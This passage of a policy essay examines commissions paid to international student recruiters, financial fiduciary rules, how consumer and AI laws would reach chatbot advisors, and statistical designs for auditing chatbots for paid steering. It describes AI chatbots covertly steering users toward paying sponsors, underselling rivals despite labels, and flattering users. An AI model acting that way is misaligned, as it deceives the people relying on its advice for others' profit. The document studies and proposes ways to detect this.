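Institutions and regulators can view the reports, with some details removed, but the student, the agents and the rest of the public cannot. The department expects institutions to use the information, which includes how many transfers each agent arranged, to choose better agents. A college that wants more students could also use it to learn which agents to approach and roughly what it would have to pay them. Institutions must publish a list of the agents they work with, so the student can at least find out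 that a relationship exists.

### The American ban and its exception

Under a much older US rule in the Higher Education Act, a college that takes part in federal student aid may not pay recruiters commissions or bonuses based on how many students they enroll. The US Department of Education can fine a college that breaks the rule or end its access to federal aid. Whistleblowers can also sue on the government's behalf. In 2009, the University of Phoenix agreed to pay $67.5 million to settle such a suit, without admitting wrongdoing.

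The ban does not apply to recruiting foreign students who live abroad and cannot receive federal aid. An American university may therefore pay an agent in Dhaka for each student recruited, but it may not pay a recruiter in Ohio that way. The exception makes sense if the ban is meant to protect federal money, but it has little to do with who needs protection from bad advice, since a family in Dhaka probably knows less about American colleges than a family in Ohio does.

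Payments for recruitment have also continued in another form. In 2011, the Department of Education issued guidance that allowed a company to take a share of tuition if it recruited students as part of a bundle of services, such as running online courses. 2U, which now owns edX, built much of its business on such agreements.

### Australia's ban on transfer commissions

Australia's ban targets the second commission an agent could earn by moving a student to another institution after she had started her course (an onshore transfer).

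The Australian Government Department of Education considered doing nothing, educating students, or banning the commission. It expected poaching to continue or get worse if it did nothing. Educating students would have meant providing fact sheets and information sessions, and encouraging students to ask what their agents earned. Most of the organizations the department consulted doubted that this would work, because good agents already behaved well and bad ones would have no reason to change. The department agreed and chose the ban.

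The government announced the ban in October 2023 but took more than two years to put it into effect. The PIE News' *Australia tightens agent commission rules for onshore transfers* (2026) reports that Hill signed the amendment on January 16, 2026. It applies to students whom a new institution accepts after March 31, 2026.

Suppose the student from Dhaka begins her master's degree in Melbourne, and after a semester an agent suggests a cheaper college. Under the department's *Ban on the payment of agent commissions for onshore transfers*, the college may not give the agent anything of value for recruiting her. The ban covers money, bonuses, gifts and free services, whether they go to the agent or the agent's associates. It still applies if she has withdrawn from her first course or the university has canceled her enrollment.

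Institutions may still pay commission in some cases:

- The student finishes her main course before starting another one, such as a bachelor's graduate who begins a master's.
- She moves through a package of courses that her visa already covers, such as an English course followed by a degree, at the institutions named in the package.
- The new institution accepted her on or before March 31, 2026, even if some of the commission falls due later.

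The ban has no exception for hardship, or for a student whose college has failed to deliver her course. She can still change institutions with an agent's help, but the new institution can't pay the agent, who may work for free or charge her a fee.

A fee reduces the agent's temptation but doesn't necessarily remove it. The department assumed an average commission of A$511 for a transfer and an average fee of A$255. With λ at 0.2, the commission could lead an agent to recommend a transfer that left the student up to A$2,555 worse off. If the fee is due only when she transfers, it could still lead the agent to recommend one that left her up to A$1,275 worse off. Because the student pays the fee herself, she will at least know about it.

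The ban doesn't cover the commission for first bringing a student to Australia, so the agent in Dhaka has as much reason as before to prefer Melbourne to a Munich university that pays no commission. The ban may slightly improve his choice among Australian courses, since a poor match no longer earns him a second commission.

### What the official estimate assumes

The department estimated that the ban would bring a net benefit of A$30.4 million over ten years, although the figure is A$26.7 million elsewhere in the same analysis. It assumed that of the about 36,000 students a year who would otherwise have transferred with an agent's help, a third would still use an agent, a third would transfer on their own, and a third would no longer transfer. The department had no data on how students would respond, so it chose an even split for simplicity.

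It also assumed that 10 percent of those who no longer transfer would leave Australian education altogether. The result is quite sensitive to this number.

| Share of students no longer transferring who leave | Net benefit over ten years |
|---|---|
| 10% (central case) | A$30.4 million |
| 20% | A$7.8 million |
| 100% | −A$172.6 million |

The figures are linear, so the net benefit would disappear if about 23 percent left. The department considered the last row an extreme and unlikely case. Its published tests did not vary the even split.

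All of the A$122.2 million in measured benefits is commission that institutions no longer pay. For 2025, the saving is A$14.2 million, or A$511 for each of about 27,800 students. The agents' loss for the same year is only A$2.6 million, mainly because the department counted their lost profit rather than their lost income. Counting profit is reasonable if agents stop doing the work and do something else useful instead, but less so for the third of students they continue to help.

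Students do worse in this calculation, which puts their costs at A$26.4 million in new agents' fees and gives no monetary value to better advice. The department argues that its estimate is conservative because it treated every transfer as genuine, and that preventing harmful transfers would add further benefits. This is plausible, but the case for the ban depends much more on those unmeasured benefits than on the A$30.4 million.

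### Results so far

No figures on transfers since the ban took effect appear to be public. The department plans to watch for fewer transfers, stable or better completion rates, and favorable comments from the sector.

On July 13, 2026, the regulators for higher education (TEQSA) and vocational education (ASQA) gave the first public sign of possible evasion in a joint alert, which appears on TEQSA's *Engagement* page. They were concerned about advertising that seemed inconsistent with the ban's intent, and about referral and incentive arrangements "that preserve commission-based behaviour." They told institutions to review their contracts and threatened action against those that managed the risks badly. ICEF Monitor's *Joint sector alert sends a clear compliance message to Australian higher education* (2026) notes that the two agencies rarely issue joint statements. The alert shows that regulators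 suspect evasion, but it doesn't name any offenders or estimate how many there are.

In October 2023, ITECA (2023), which represents private colleges, welcomed the ban but warned that agents could get around it by charging colleges "marketing fees." The law now defines commission broadly enough to cover many such payments. The department has also warned institutions against hiding commissions in payments for other services, for example by paying far above the market rate. But an institution's permanent employees don't count as agents, so a college could apparently still pay them a bonus for each transferring student.

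Even a large fall in transfers would be difficult to interpret. *New restrictions on onshore applications for student visas* (Norton, 2026) describes a new general rule that people in Australia on a student visa must leave the country to apply for another one, unless they are moving to a higher level of qualification. Some transfers require a new visa, so this rule could reduce them regardless of what agents earn. Earlier visa changes were already affecting vocational colleges, which had received most of the agent-assisted transfers. The ban covered only the last three months of the year to June 2026, but the number of vocational student visas granted to people in Australia in that year was a third of its 2022–23 peak.

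A better test would compare students who used agents with students who transferred on their own. The visa rules affect both groups, so a much steeper fall in transfers among those who used agents would suggest that the ban had an effect. Some students would stop using agents but still transfer, so the total number of transfers would also have to fall.

### Fiduciary duty in annuity sales

Stronger evidence that rules can change advice comes from finance, where researchers can compare the products advisors sell. Two American studies examine annuities, contracts in which a saver pays an insurer and receives money back later, often as retirement income.

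Egan, Ge and Tang (2022), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, studied variable annuities, whose value depends on investments. Insurers usually paid brokers more for selling annuities with higher expenses and poorer investment options. Sales were about five times as sensitive to the broker's financial interest as to the investor's. In 2016, the US Department of Labor issued a rule that would impose a fiduciary duty on brokers when they advised on retirement accounts. Sales of high-expense annuities then fell by 52 percent, and insurers made cheaper products more available.

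A federal appeals court struck down the rule in 2018, so most of this change came from firms preparing for a duty that never fully took effect. Other things also changed in those years, but a shift toward cheaper products is what one would expect if the duty influenced firms.

Some American states impose a fiduciary duty on brokers and others do not. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2019) compares annuity sales in counties on either side of the borders between them. The duty raised risk-adjusted returns by about 0.25 percentage points a year, or roughly $250 a year on $100,000. This is better evidence than the Boston audit, because the advisors in that audit had chosen which rules to work under.

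These duties apply to the advisor or their firm, and a client who loses money may be able to bring a claim. Standard 4 uses similar words about the student's best interest but depends on the institution that pays the agent. The annuity studies therefore support giving agents their own duty more than they support the Australian version.

### Commission bans in Britain and Australia

Britain banned commissions on new retail investment advice at the end of 2012, and advisors had to charge their clients instead. A 2014 review by Europe Economics for the financial regulator found that sales had moved away from products that used to pay high commissions. This suggests commissions had influenced the advice, although Britain also raised the qualifications advisors needed, and the review could not fully separate the effects of the two changes.

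The ban may have made advice harder to get for people with little money. The *Financial Advice Market Review* (2016), by the British government and the regulator, reported that the share of firms asking for a minimum portfolio of more than £100,000 rose from about 13 percent in 2013 to 32 percent in 2015. Suppose advice takes £1,200 of work. Under a 3 percent commission, a client with £200,000 would bring in £6,000 and a client with £20,000 only £600, so the richer client would help pay for the poorer one's advice. With separate fees, the poorer client would have to pay 6 percent of her savings. However, the regulator later found that 8 percent of British adults had received financial advice in the year to 2020, up from 6 percent in 2017.

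Australia banned most commissions on investment advice in 2013 and required advisors to act in the client's best interests. However, life insurance commissions remained legal, and commissions under older arrangements could continue until 2021. Many advisors also worked for banks that sold their own investment products, so the bank could profit from a recommendation without paying a commission.

In 2018, Australia's financial regulator reviewed the advice businesses of five large financial groups. The groups' own products made up 21 percent of the lists advisors could choose from, but received 68 percent of clients' money. In a sample of files in which advisors recommended switching to one of these products, 75 percent did not show that the advisor had complied with the best-interests duty. The regulator judged that 10 percent of the advice would probably leave the client significantly worse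 off.

Education could develop the same problem if colleges respond to commission bans by buying agencies. Australian institutions must now notify their regulator within ten business days if they begin to own or control an agent, or if an agent begins to own or control them. The rule doesn't forbid such ownership or control.

The number of financial advisors in Australia fell from about 28,000 at the end of 2018 to under 16,000 in 2023. The commission ban can't explain most of this fall, because it began more than five years after the ban, when advisors faced new exams and education requirements and the big banks were leaving the business. But the fall shows how much the supply of advice can shrink when rules and costs accumulate.

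A ban on all commissions for recruiting students would have a similar drawback. Families would have to pay agents themselves, and those who could not afford to would go without an agent's help. A fee due only on enrollment would still reward the agent for sending a student abroad this year, whereas a flat fee would pay him the same if he advised her to wait.

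## Which rules reach AI advisors

A placement firm could replace its human agents with a chatbot. The rules on agents would then protect the student from Dhaka only if they also covered software and its operator. Lawmakers wrote most of the relevant law before people used chatbots to choose where to study, so whether it covers them depends largely on definitions meant for agents, search engines and advertisers.

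The table shows how the main laws apply to a chatbot run by a recruiter that earns a commission on each enrollment, a general chatbot with labeled ads beside its answers, and a chatbot that flatters users but has no sponsor.

| Law | Recruiter's chatbot | Labeled ads | Flattery without a sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian rules on education agents | Yes, through the university | Probably not | No |
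| US ban on deceptive practices | Yes, if the payment is hidden | If users mistake an ad for advice | If the operator falsely claims objectivity |
| EU duty to disclose paid ranking | If payment buys a better position | If payment also affects the answer | No |
| EU ban on manipulative AI | In extreme cases | Unlikely | In extreme cases |
| US state chatbot laws | Rarely | Rarely | Mainly companion chatbots |

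### A recruiter's chatbot in Australia

Australia's new definition of an education agent took effect on December 5, 2025, according to ASQA. It depends on what the agent does, whereas the old one depended on a formal relationship between the agent and an institution. In the act published by the Federal Register of Legislation, the definition covers any "entity", inside or outside Australia, that recruits overseas students for an institution, gives them information or advice about enrolling, or otherwise deals with them.

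The company that runs a chatbot is an entity, though the chatbot itself is not. If the chatbot recommends a Melbourne university and helps the student apply, the company is an education agent, just as it would be if someone in its office had done the same. In a 2024 refund case, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's mistakes, although the airline had tried to separate itself from them.

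The Australian Government Department of Education explains that the definition of an agent does not automatically exclude any kind of platform. Online tools that only process payments or applications generally fall outside it, but a company that adds advice to such a tool becomes an agent.

The definition of commission is just as broad. It includes payments through a third party, and the agent's "associates" include any shareholder with at least 15 percent of the company. A university therefore can't avoid the rules by paying the chatbot's parent company.

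The university must record the firm's part in each enrollment, and its other duties concerning agents also cover its dealings with the firm. TEQSA's *Education agents and commissions* reminds institutions of the ban on transfer commissions, which has no exception for software.

But these duties fall on the university rather than the firm. A regulator can ask the university what it paid the firm, but the university may never have seen the system prompt, and a firm that also recruits for the university's rivals has good reason not to show it. The rules don't cover payments by a German university.

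Read literally, the definition might even cover general chatbots. ChatGPT gives students information about enrolling at particular universities, and the definition requires neither a contract nor a payment. The department also lists digital marketing among its examples of dealing with students. But it says that payments for general activities unconnected to an individual student may not count as commission. An ad that a university buys by the view is therefore probably not commission, while a fee for each student who enrolls is. It is less clear whether an ad billed by the click counts.

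The Parliamentary Library's *Education Legislation Amendment (Integrity and Other Measures) Bill 2025* records complaints that the definition of an agent is too broad. If it covered every chatbot, each university would have to list OpenAI and Google as its agents, and students would learn very little from the list. Regulators would probably prefer a narrower reading.

### Advice that needs a license

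Visa advice is more tightly regulated. The department notes that anyone who gives migration advice in Australia must be a registered migration agent, a lawyer or exempt. Australia's Migration Act lets people pass on information that someone else produced if they don't add substantial comment, so a chatbot that links to the official visa page should be legally safe. One that tells the student how to present her savings to the visa officer looks much more like a migration agent. Only individuals can register, so an operator offering this service would need a registered person to take responsibility for it. An agent in Dhaka does not need Australian registration, but it isn't clear which country a chatbot gives its advice in.

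In the United States, anyone in the business of advising others on securities for pay generally has to register as an investment adviser and owes clients a fiduciary duty. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said in 2017 that these rules cover automated advisers. Publishers are exempt, and in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court applied that exemption to newsletters that gave every reader the same advice. A chatbot that bases its advice on a user's age, savings and worries is much less like a newsletter, but its operator could argue that it runs a general-purpose tool rather than an investment business.

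In 2023, the SEC proposed a rule that would have required brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralize conflicts of interest in the technology they used to guide investors, including chatbots. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

American law also prohibits "abusive" practices in consumer finance, such as taking unreasonable advantage of a customer's reasonable reliance on a company to act in her interests. In 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance applying this to comparison websites that rank loans or credit cards by what the website earns. It withdrew the guidance in 2025, but the statute remains. The law would fit the student's situation quite well if she asked an AI advisor about American loans, but it does not cover the choice of university.

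### Labeled ads and deception in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. Leaving something out can also be deceptive. A clearly labeled ad below an answer easily passes this test, as long as the advertiser's payment doesn't affect the answer.

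The FTC told search companies in 2013 that users must be able to distinguish paid results from unpaid ones, whatever form search takes in the future. It later applied the same idea to LendEDU, a student loan comparison website that called its rankings objective. The FTC alleged that lenders could pay for higher positions, and LendEDU settled in 2020 for $350,000.

That case is close to the recruiter's chatbot. If the firm tells the student it has matched universities to her goals, but the system prompt puts those that pay the highest commissions first, the FTC could make much the same argument. A chatbot that never claims to be objective would be a harder case. In a 2023 blog post, FTC staff wrote that people should know when an AI product steers them toward something because of a commercial relationship. The post does not bind companies, but it indicates how staff read the law at the time.

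Labeling a recommendation as sponsored may not be enough to prevent deception, because the FTC looks at the overall impression the recommendation gives. In Salvi and colleagues' book experiment, the chatbot labeled the sponsored book but undersold the others, and most people noticed no bias. An operator that instructed its chatbot to do this could be deceiving people despite the label, but the FTC would have to obtain the instructions or infer them from many answers.

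The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice, and consumers can't sue under the FTC Act. State consumer laws partly fill these gaps. The act does cover conduct in the United States that harms people abroad, so it may protect the student from an American operator even though she lives in Dhaka.

In January 2026, Senator Edward Markey wrote to OpenAI and other companies with concerns about advertising in chatbots. When ads were about to start in Europe that August, Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026) reported that it was still unclear how regulators would approach them.

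### Paid rankings and manipulation in the European Union

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, as amended in 2019, bans search results that don't clearly disclose paid ads or payments for higher ranking. It defines ranking as the relative prominence a company gives to products, whatever technology it uses. This definition seems broad enough to cover a list of degrees that a chatbot gives in answer to a student's query, but it less clearly covers a paragraph that recommends only one degree.

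According to the amending directive, a seller pays indirectly for its ranking if it accepts a higher commission that specifically leads to a better position. Suppose every university in a recruiter's catalog pays 15 percent, and Melbourne then agrees to pay 18 percent to appear first. The recruiter must disclose that Melbourne has paid for its position. If Melbourne also pays 15 percent, this rule doesn't require the recruiter to disclose anything, even though the Munich university is missing because it pays nothing. The general ban on misleading omissions might still apply.

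The EU's Digital Services Act has rules for labeling ads, but they apply to online platforms, which store users' content and show it to the public. A chatbot that talks with users privately doesn't obviously fit that description.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. An unsuitable degree that uses up a family's savings could plausibly count as significant harm. The other conditions are harder to meet, and according to the act's preamble, lawful advertising is not in itself manipulative. The act's stricter requirements for AI in education mainly concern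 systems that admit, place or assess students, rather than those that advise applicants.

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on November 11, would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would keep the existing bans on misleading and aggressive practices. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes a new general ban on online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, with fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. The ban would cover every company with an online interface that deals with consumers, whether or not its chatbot is a platform.

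The proposal also has special rules for AI agents that make contracts. In *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, Dolejš explains that users would have to choose whether to approve every contract, only some kinds, or none. A duty to provide information is meant to stop the software from becoming a "double agent". A chatbot that only recommends Melbourne would probably fall outside these rules. The rules could apply if the chatbot also signed a contract for a paid application service, even if the student approved the purchase.

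Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, considers the agent rules especially important. He argues in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) that the proposal fills gaps left by the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. The Commission's impact assessment draws on his work, so he is not a neutral judge. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects that the proposal leaves too much responsibility with users. The experiments on disclosure support this concern, because many people who receive a warning don't use it.

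The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to negotiate the text. It would apply 12 months after it enters into force, and all of it would be binding by 2030 at the latest, according to a timetable cited by Busch and colleagues. Both the current directive and the proposal protect consumers in the EU, so they would help a student in Munich more than one in Dhaka.

### Flattery without a sponsor

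Consumer law does little for someone whom a chatbot has merely flattered, because "This is an excellent plan" is an opinion and the operator has no payment to disclose. The FTC could act if an operator advertised its chatbot as objective while knowing that it agreed with nearly everyone. The FTC could also call severe flattery an unfair practice, but it would have to show that the flattery caused substantial harm, that users could not reasonably avoid the harm, and that the benefits did not outweigh it.

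The AI Act's ban also applies when there is no sponsor, and according to its preamble, the company need not have intended the harm. But the ban covers techniques that appreciably impair someone's ability to decide, and ordinary praise falls well short of that.

American states have concentrated on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind known minors every three hours to take a break. New York has a similar law, but neither law requires honest advice about a degree. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots requires them to identify any ad in the conversation and disclose the business relationship behind it. That is closer to what the student needs, but the law covers only mental health chatbots.

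Washington State's House Bill 2225, introduced in January 2026, addresses flattery more directly. It lists excessive praise meant to foster emotional attachment or prolong use among the manipulative techniques that companion chatbots should not use on minors. The bill does not cover a 23-year-old asking an AI advisor about master's degrees, because the user is an adult and the advisor is not a companion chatbot.

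State attorneys general read existing law more broadly. In December 2025, dozens sent AI companies a letter warning that "sycophantic and delusional outputs" could violate state laws and asking for safeguards and independent audits. The letter was mainly about users who had died or suffered serious psychological harm. Families have also sued chatbot companies over deaths, partly by arguing that the chatbot was a defective product. A student who only lost money usually could not make that claim, because product liability generally requires personal injury or property damage.

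The American Bar Association's model rules require lawyers to give candid advice, and according to the commentary, they should do so even when the client will find it unpalatable. No general rule requires the same of AI advisors.

### A duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars would extend such professional duties to technology companies. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin argues that companies that invite people's trust and collect sensitive information about them should owe those people duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. He expects less of these companies than of doctors or lawyers and would let them earn money from advertising, but he would not let them betray the trust they have encouraged.

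In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog go further, proposing to forbid companies from using people's data or designing products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. Because a system prompt is part of a chatbot's design, the duty could cover instructions to favor partner universities.

Aguirre, Dempsey, Surden and Reiner applied the idea directly to AI in *AI Loyalty* (2020). They call an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimizes conflicts of interest, makes the rest transparent and puts users' interests first. They discuss ways to encourage this, from market pressure to regulation.

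The main advantage of fiduciary law for the student is that she might not have to prove that Munich would have been better. Traditionally, a trustee who secretly profits from the role must generally hand over the profit even if the beneficiary lost nothing. If the placement firm owed her this duty and secretly took A$5,400 from Melbourne, she could claim that money.

Courts are unlikely to impose a duty of loyalty without new legislation. In August 2025, the UK Supreme Court held that car dealers who arranged loans for customers, and received commissions from the lenders, did not owe those customers this duty. The dealers were pursuing their own interest in selling cars and had not promised to set it aside. One customer won under consumer credit law instead, partly because the commission was so large. A university recruiter could use the same defense for its chatbot, though a chatbot that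 promises to find the best university for a student comes closer to promising to set the recruiter's interest aside.

### Who would owe the duty

If the student uses a recruiter's app inside ChatGPT, the recruiter controls the catalog and OpenAI decides whether to suggest the app, so a duty on only one of them would not cover what the other does. The most workable rule may be that each company is responsible for the conflicts of interest it creates or profits from.

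Even that would leave out universities that have web pages written to influence chatbots, because neither company profits from them. Qiu and Mei argue that the remedy should depend on the source of influence, with disclosure for paid advertising, antitrust enforcement when a platform favors its own products, and better security when outsiders manipulate the system.

Lina Khan and David Pozen raise a more basic problem in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Directors of American companies already owe duties to shareholders, who may benefit from practices that harm users. Balkin replied that companies have to pursue profit within the law, so a legal duty to users would limit what directors may do for shareholders. This seems right, but Khan and Pozen also doubt that a vague duty can restrain a company whose main source of income conflicts with it. They worry that such a duty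 could divert attention from stronger remedies, such as changing the business model or breaking up dominant companies.

### How a user would prove a breach

Proof is harder if she wants compensation for bad advice rather than the firm's secret profit. Suppose an instruction in the system prompt raises the number of students to whom a chatbot recommends Melbourne from 30 to 45 out of 100, and steers nobody away from it. The operator has steered 15 students, but each of the 45 has only a one in three chance of being among them. A claimant in an ordinary civil case has to show that something is more likely than not, so none of the 45 could win on these figures alone. The instruction would have to raise the number above 60 before any of them could.

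A regulator could avoid this problem by penalizing the instruction itself or by suing on behalf of the whole group. It would need access to the prompts, payment records and logs, as well as a baseline to compare them with.

Flattery is even harder to address under these rules. If nobody paid for the answer, the student has no secret profit to claim, and her complaint is about careless advice. A duty of loyalty would cover it if she could show that the operator tolerated flattery to keep her subscribed. Otherwise she would need to rely on a duty of care, and a court would have to decide how much encouragement a reasonable advisor gives.

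### Whether free services could survive

A strict duty of loyalty might make free AI advisors unprofitable, just as a commission ban can make human advice too expensive for poorer clients. The risk depends on how the operator earns its money. Balkin's version of the duty would allow labeled ads, so a free chatbot could keep them if they didn't affect its answers. ChatGPT's ads also earn less than a dollar a year per user ($1 billion across 1.2 billion weekly users), though its advertising is growing quickly and many of those users don't see ads.

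A recruiter that runs a chatbot has more income at stake per user. Even the Australian department's low average commission of A$1,021 per student is hundreds of times what a year of ads brings in from one ChatGPT user. If loyalty meant giving up commissions, the recruiter would have to charge students or find other income. Fiduciary law usually lets a client consent to a conflict of interest once the advisor has fully explained it. Operators would probably ask for that consent in a box that users tick before the first question, and the duty would then protect the student little better than an ordinary disclosure.

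## How to test an AI advisor for steering

A regulator that wants to penalize steering needs evidence that payment changed the advice. The most direct test is to change who pays, keep everything else the same and see whether the recommendations change. An audit that changes one feature of a request in this way is called a paired test. Only the operator can change who pays, so what an auditor can find out depends heavily on whether the operator cooperates.

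### Assigning sponsorship at random

Suppose the placement firm agrees to an audit. It gives the auditor a copy of its chatbot that no real student uses, and the auditor writes profiles of invented students, including the engineer from Dhaka. Before each test conversation, software flips a coin to decide whether the firm's records list the Melbourne university as paying commission. The auditor then applies Qiu and Mei's measure of commercial influence to the payment by calculating

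S = P(recommend X | X pays) − P(recommend X | X does not pay)

where X is the Melbourne degree and the vertical bar means "given that". Apart from chance, only the payment can explain a difference between the two groups of conversations. A baseline skew toward Melbourne raises both probabilities, so it mostly cancels out. Wu and colleagues drew their sponsoring airlines at random for this reason, and Salvi and colleagues did the same with sponsored books.

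The auditor should use the coin flip to set the payment record itself, not just the system prompt. The firm's catalog might contain only universities that pay. If the auditor edits only the prompt, Melbourne stays in the catalog for both groups and Munich is missing for both. S could then be zero even though payment determined which universities the chatbot could recommend.

Auditors should also list the competing universities before they read any answers, or they may overlook one that the chatbot never mentions. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) makes this the first step in auditing brand recommendations. It also offers two ways to score a shortlist. One is the share of lists that place an option in the top k. The other is the option's average reciprocal rank, which counts first place as 1, second as 1/2, third as 1/3 and absence as 0.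 If payment moved Melbourne from third place to first on every list of three, its top-three share would stay at 100 percent, but its average reciprocal rank would rise from 0.33 to 1.

The form of the question can matter as much as the feature under test. Labor economists have long used paired tests, sending employers identical résumés under different names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study in which Vohra and Ravikiran gave AI models applications for jobs, loans and medical care that differed only by name. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Asking the models to rank applicants instead of rating them affected the results about as much as changing the names. An audit of advice should therefore use questions like the ones students ask, and the auditor should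 decide how to score the answers in advance.

The chatbot may ask questions, so each invented student needs a fact sheet to answer from. The auditor should run the two groups of conversations over the same hours, mixed together in random order, because a company can change how it runs a model without announcing a new version, as Žatuchin (2026) warns in *The Dice Roll Method*. If a language model decides which answers recommend Melbourne, it should not see who was paying, and people should check a sample of its decisions. In the replication of the flight experiments, the results depended heavily on the choice of judge.

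S measures influence but not harm. To measure harm, the auditor can include students who state a requirement that Melbourne doesn't meet, such as a limit on fees. If payment makes the chatbot recommend Melbourne to these students more often, its advice has become worse by their own standard. The auditor can establish this without knowing how Munich would have turned out.

This test would not detect one kind of steering. If the firm chose its model because the model already favored universities that pay, changing a payment record would not change which universities the model favored. To detect this, the auditor would have to run the same conversations on the models that the firm rejected.

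### How many runs an audit needs

Suppose the auditor runs 400 conversations in each group. The chatbot recommends Melbourne in 124 of them (31 percent) when Melbourne pays, and in 96 (24 percent) when it does not, so S is 7 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much this figure would vary by chance between audits, is

√(0.31 × 0.69/400 + 0.24 × 0.76/400) ≈ 0.031

or about 3.1 points. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 1 to 13 points. Payment probably influenced the advice, but the audit can't distinguish a trivial effect from one nearly twice as large as the estimate.

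The auditor can work out in advance how many runs to buy. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise of d from a rate of p₁ to p₂, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

runs. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80 percent. The table starts from a rate of 24 percent without payment.

| True effect of payment | Runs needed in each group |
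|---|---|
| 10 points | 320 |
| 7 points | 630 |
| 5 points | 1,220 |
| 2 points | 7,350 |

The audit with 400 runs had only about a 60 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 7 points, so detecting it was somewhat lucky. A null result from a similar audit would be weak evidence that the chatbot was honest. Small effects are worth looking for because an operator may advise many people. A 2-point effect would change the advice for 2,000 out of every 100,000 students.

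### Why repeated runs are not independent evidence

These calculations assume that each run gives independent evidence about how the chatbot treats students, but 400 runs of one student's question do not. Suppose payment raises recommendations of Melbourne by 20 percentage points among students who mention internships and has no effect on the rest. If 35 percent of students mention internships, the average effect is 7 points. An auditor who tests a single question will estimate an effect near 20 points if it mentions internships and near zero if it doesn't. Repeating the question more times would make the estimate more precise but would not move it toward 7.

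A standard error from 400 repeats of one question is still correct for that question. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all questions like them. The two require different estimates of error.

Statisticians measure the problem with the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of all variation that comes from differences between questions rather than between repeats. If an auditor runs each question m times, the variance of an average is larger than it would be with independent runs by a factor of

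1 + (m − 1)ρ

which they call the design effect. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people AI models name in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. With ρ at 0.258, the design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 answers carried about as much information as 407 independent ones.

Repeating the same question also can't provide more information than 1/ρ independent answers would, where ρ is the correlation between the repeated answers. When ρ is 0.258, that limit is fewer than four independent answers, however many times the question is repeated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found a much lower limit when models repeatedly rated the same item. For the model whose ratings were most correlated, ten ratings were equivalent to 1.116 independent ratings, and twenty were equivalent to only 1.123.

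Using the same students in both groups removes much of the problem. A student who loves Australia will hear about Melbourne more often whether or not the university pays, so her enthusiasm cancels out when the auditor subtracts one rate from the other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore recommends calculating the difference for each question and basing the standard error on how much those differences vary. The table applies this to the 7-point result, assuming a ρ of 0.258 and a payment effect with a standard deviation of 15 points across students.

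| 400 runs in each group | 95 percent interval for S, in points |
|---|---|
| 20 students when Melbourne pays, 20 others when it does not, 20 runs each | −8.0 to 22.0 |
| The same 20 students in both groups, 20 runs each | −1.5 to 15.5 |
| The same 100 students in both groups, 4 runs each | 0.9 to 13.1 |
| The same 400 students in both groups, 1 run each | 1.5 to 12.5 |

Even these intervals are too narrow with only 20 students, because each student counts as one group and the usual formulas need more than 20. *GYROval* (2026), which tests models' cultural values, cites a minimum of about 50. With 11 to 20 groups, a test designed to give false alarms 5 percent of the time gives them 8 to 12 percent.

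Varying the prompt's wording also helps. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), models rated how appropriately language learners had expressed themselves. The reliability of the scores (1 is perfect) was 0.78 with five runs of one prompt and 0.84 with one run each of four differently worded prompts.

Repeats are more useful when the auditor wants to know which students the chatbot steers. Žatuchin suggests a small pilot, then four times as many runs as the variance between repeats divided by the variance between questions. With ρ at 0.258, that is 4 × 0.742/0.258, or about 12 runs per student. An earlier version of *The Dice Roll Method* recommended fixed numbers of runs, but Žatuchin withdrew them after finding that they came from synthetic data. He has a commercial interest in the method because a company he works with has built it into a product.

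An audit should use the same temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words, that the firm's students get. Lowering it would make the answers less variable, but Miller advises against this because it can also change the average answer.

### Skew without a sponsor

If the operator doesn't cooperate, the auditor sees only how often the chatbot recommends Melbourne, and a high rate may have nothing to do with payment. *Where Should I Study?* gives an idea of how large a baseline skew can be. The researchers combined three genders, three economic classes and 40 nationalities into 360 student profiles, and asked three small open-weight models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B) to recommend three master's programs for each profile. The abstract reports over 25,000 recommendations, but the 21,600 responses described in the methods section should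 contain more than twice that many.

Depending on the model, 52 to 80 percent of the recommendations were for universities in the United States and Britain, though no university had paid to be recommended. These two countries have about 19 percent of the 1,503 universities in the ranking the researchers used.

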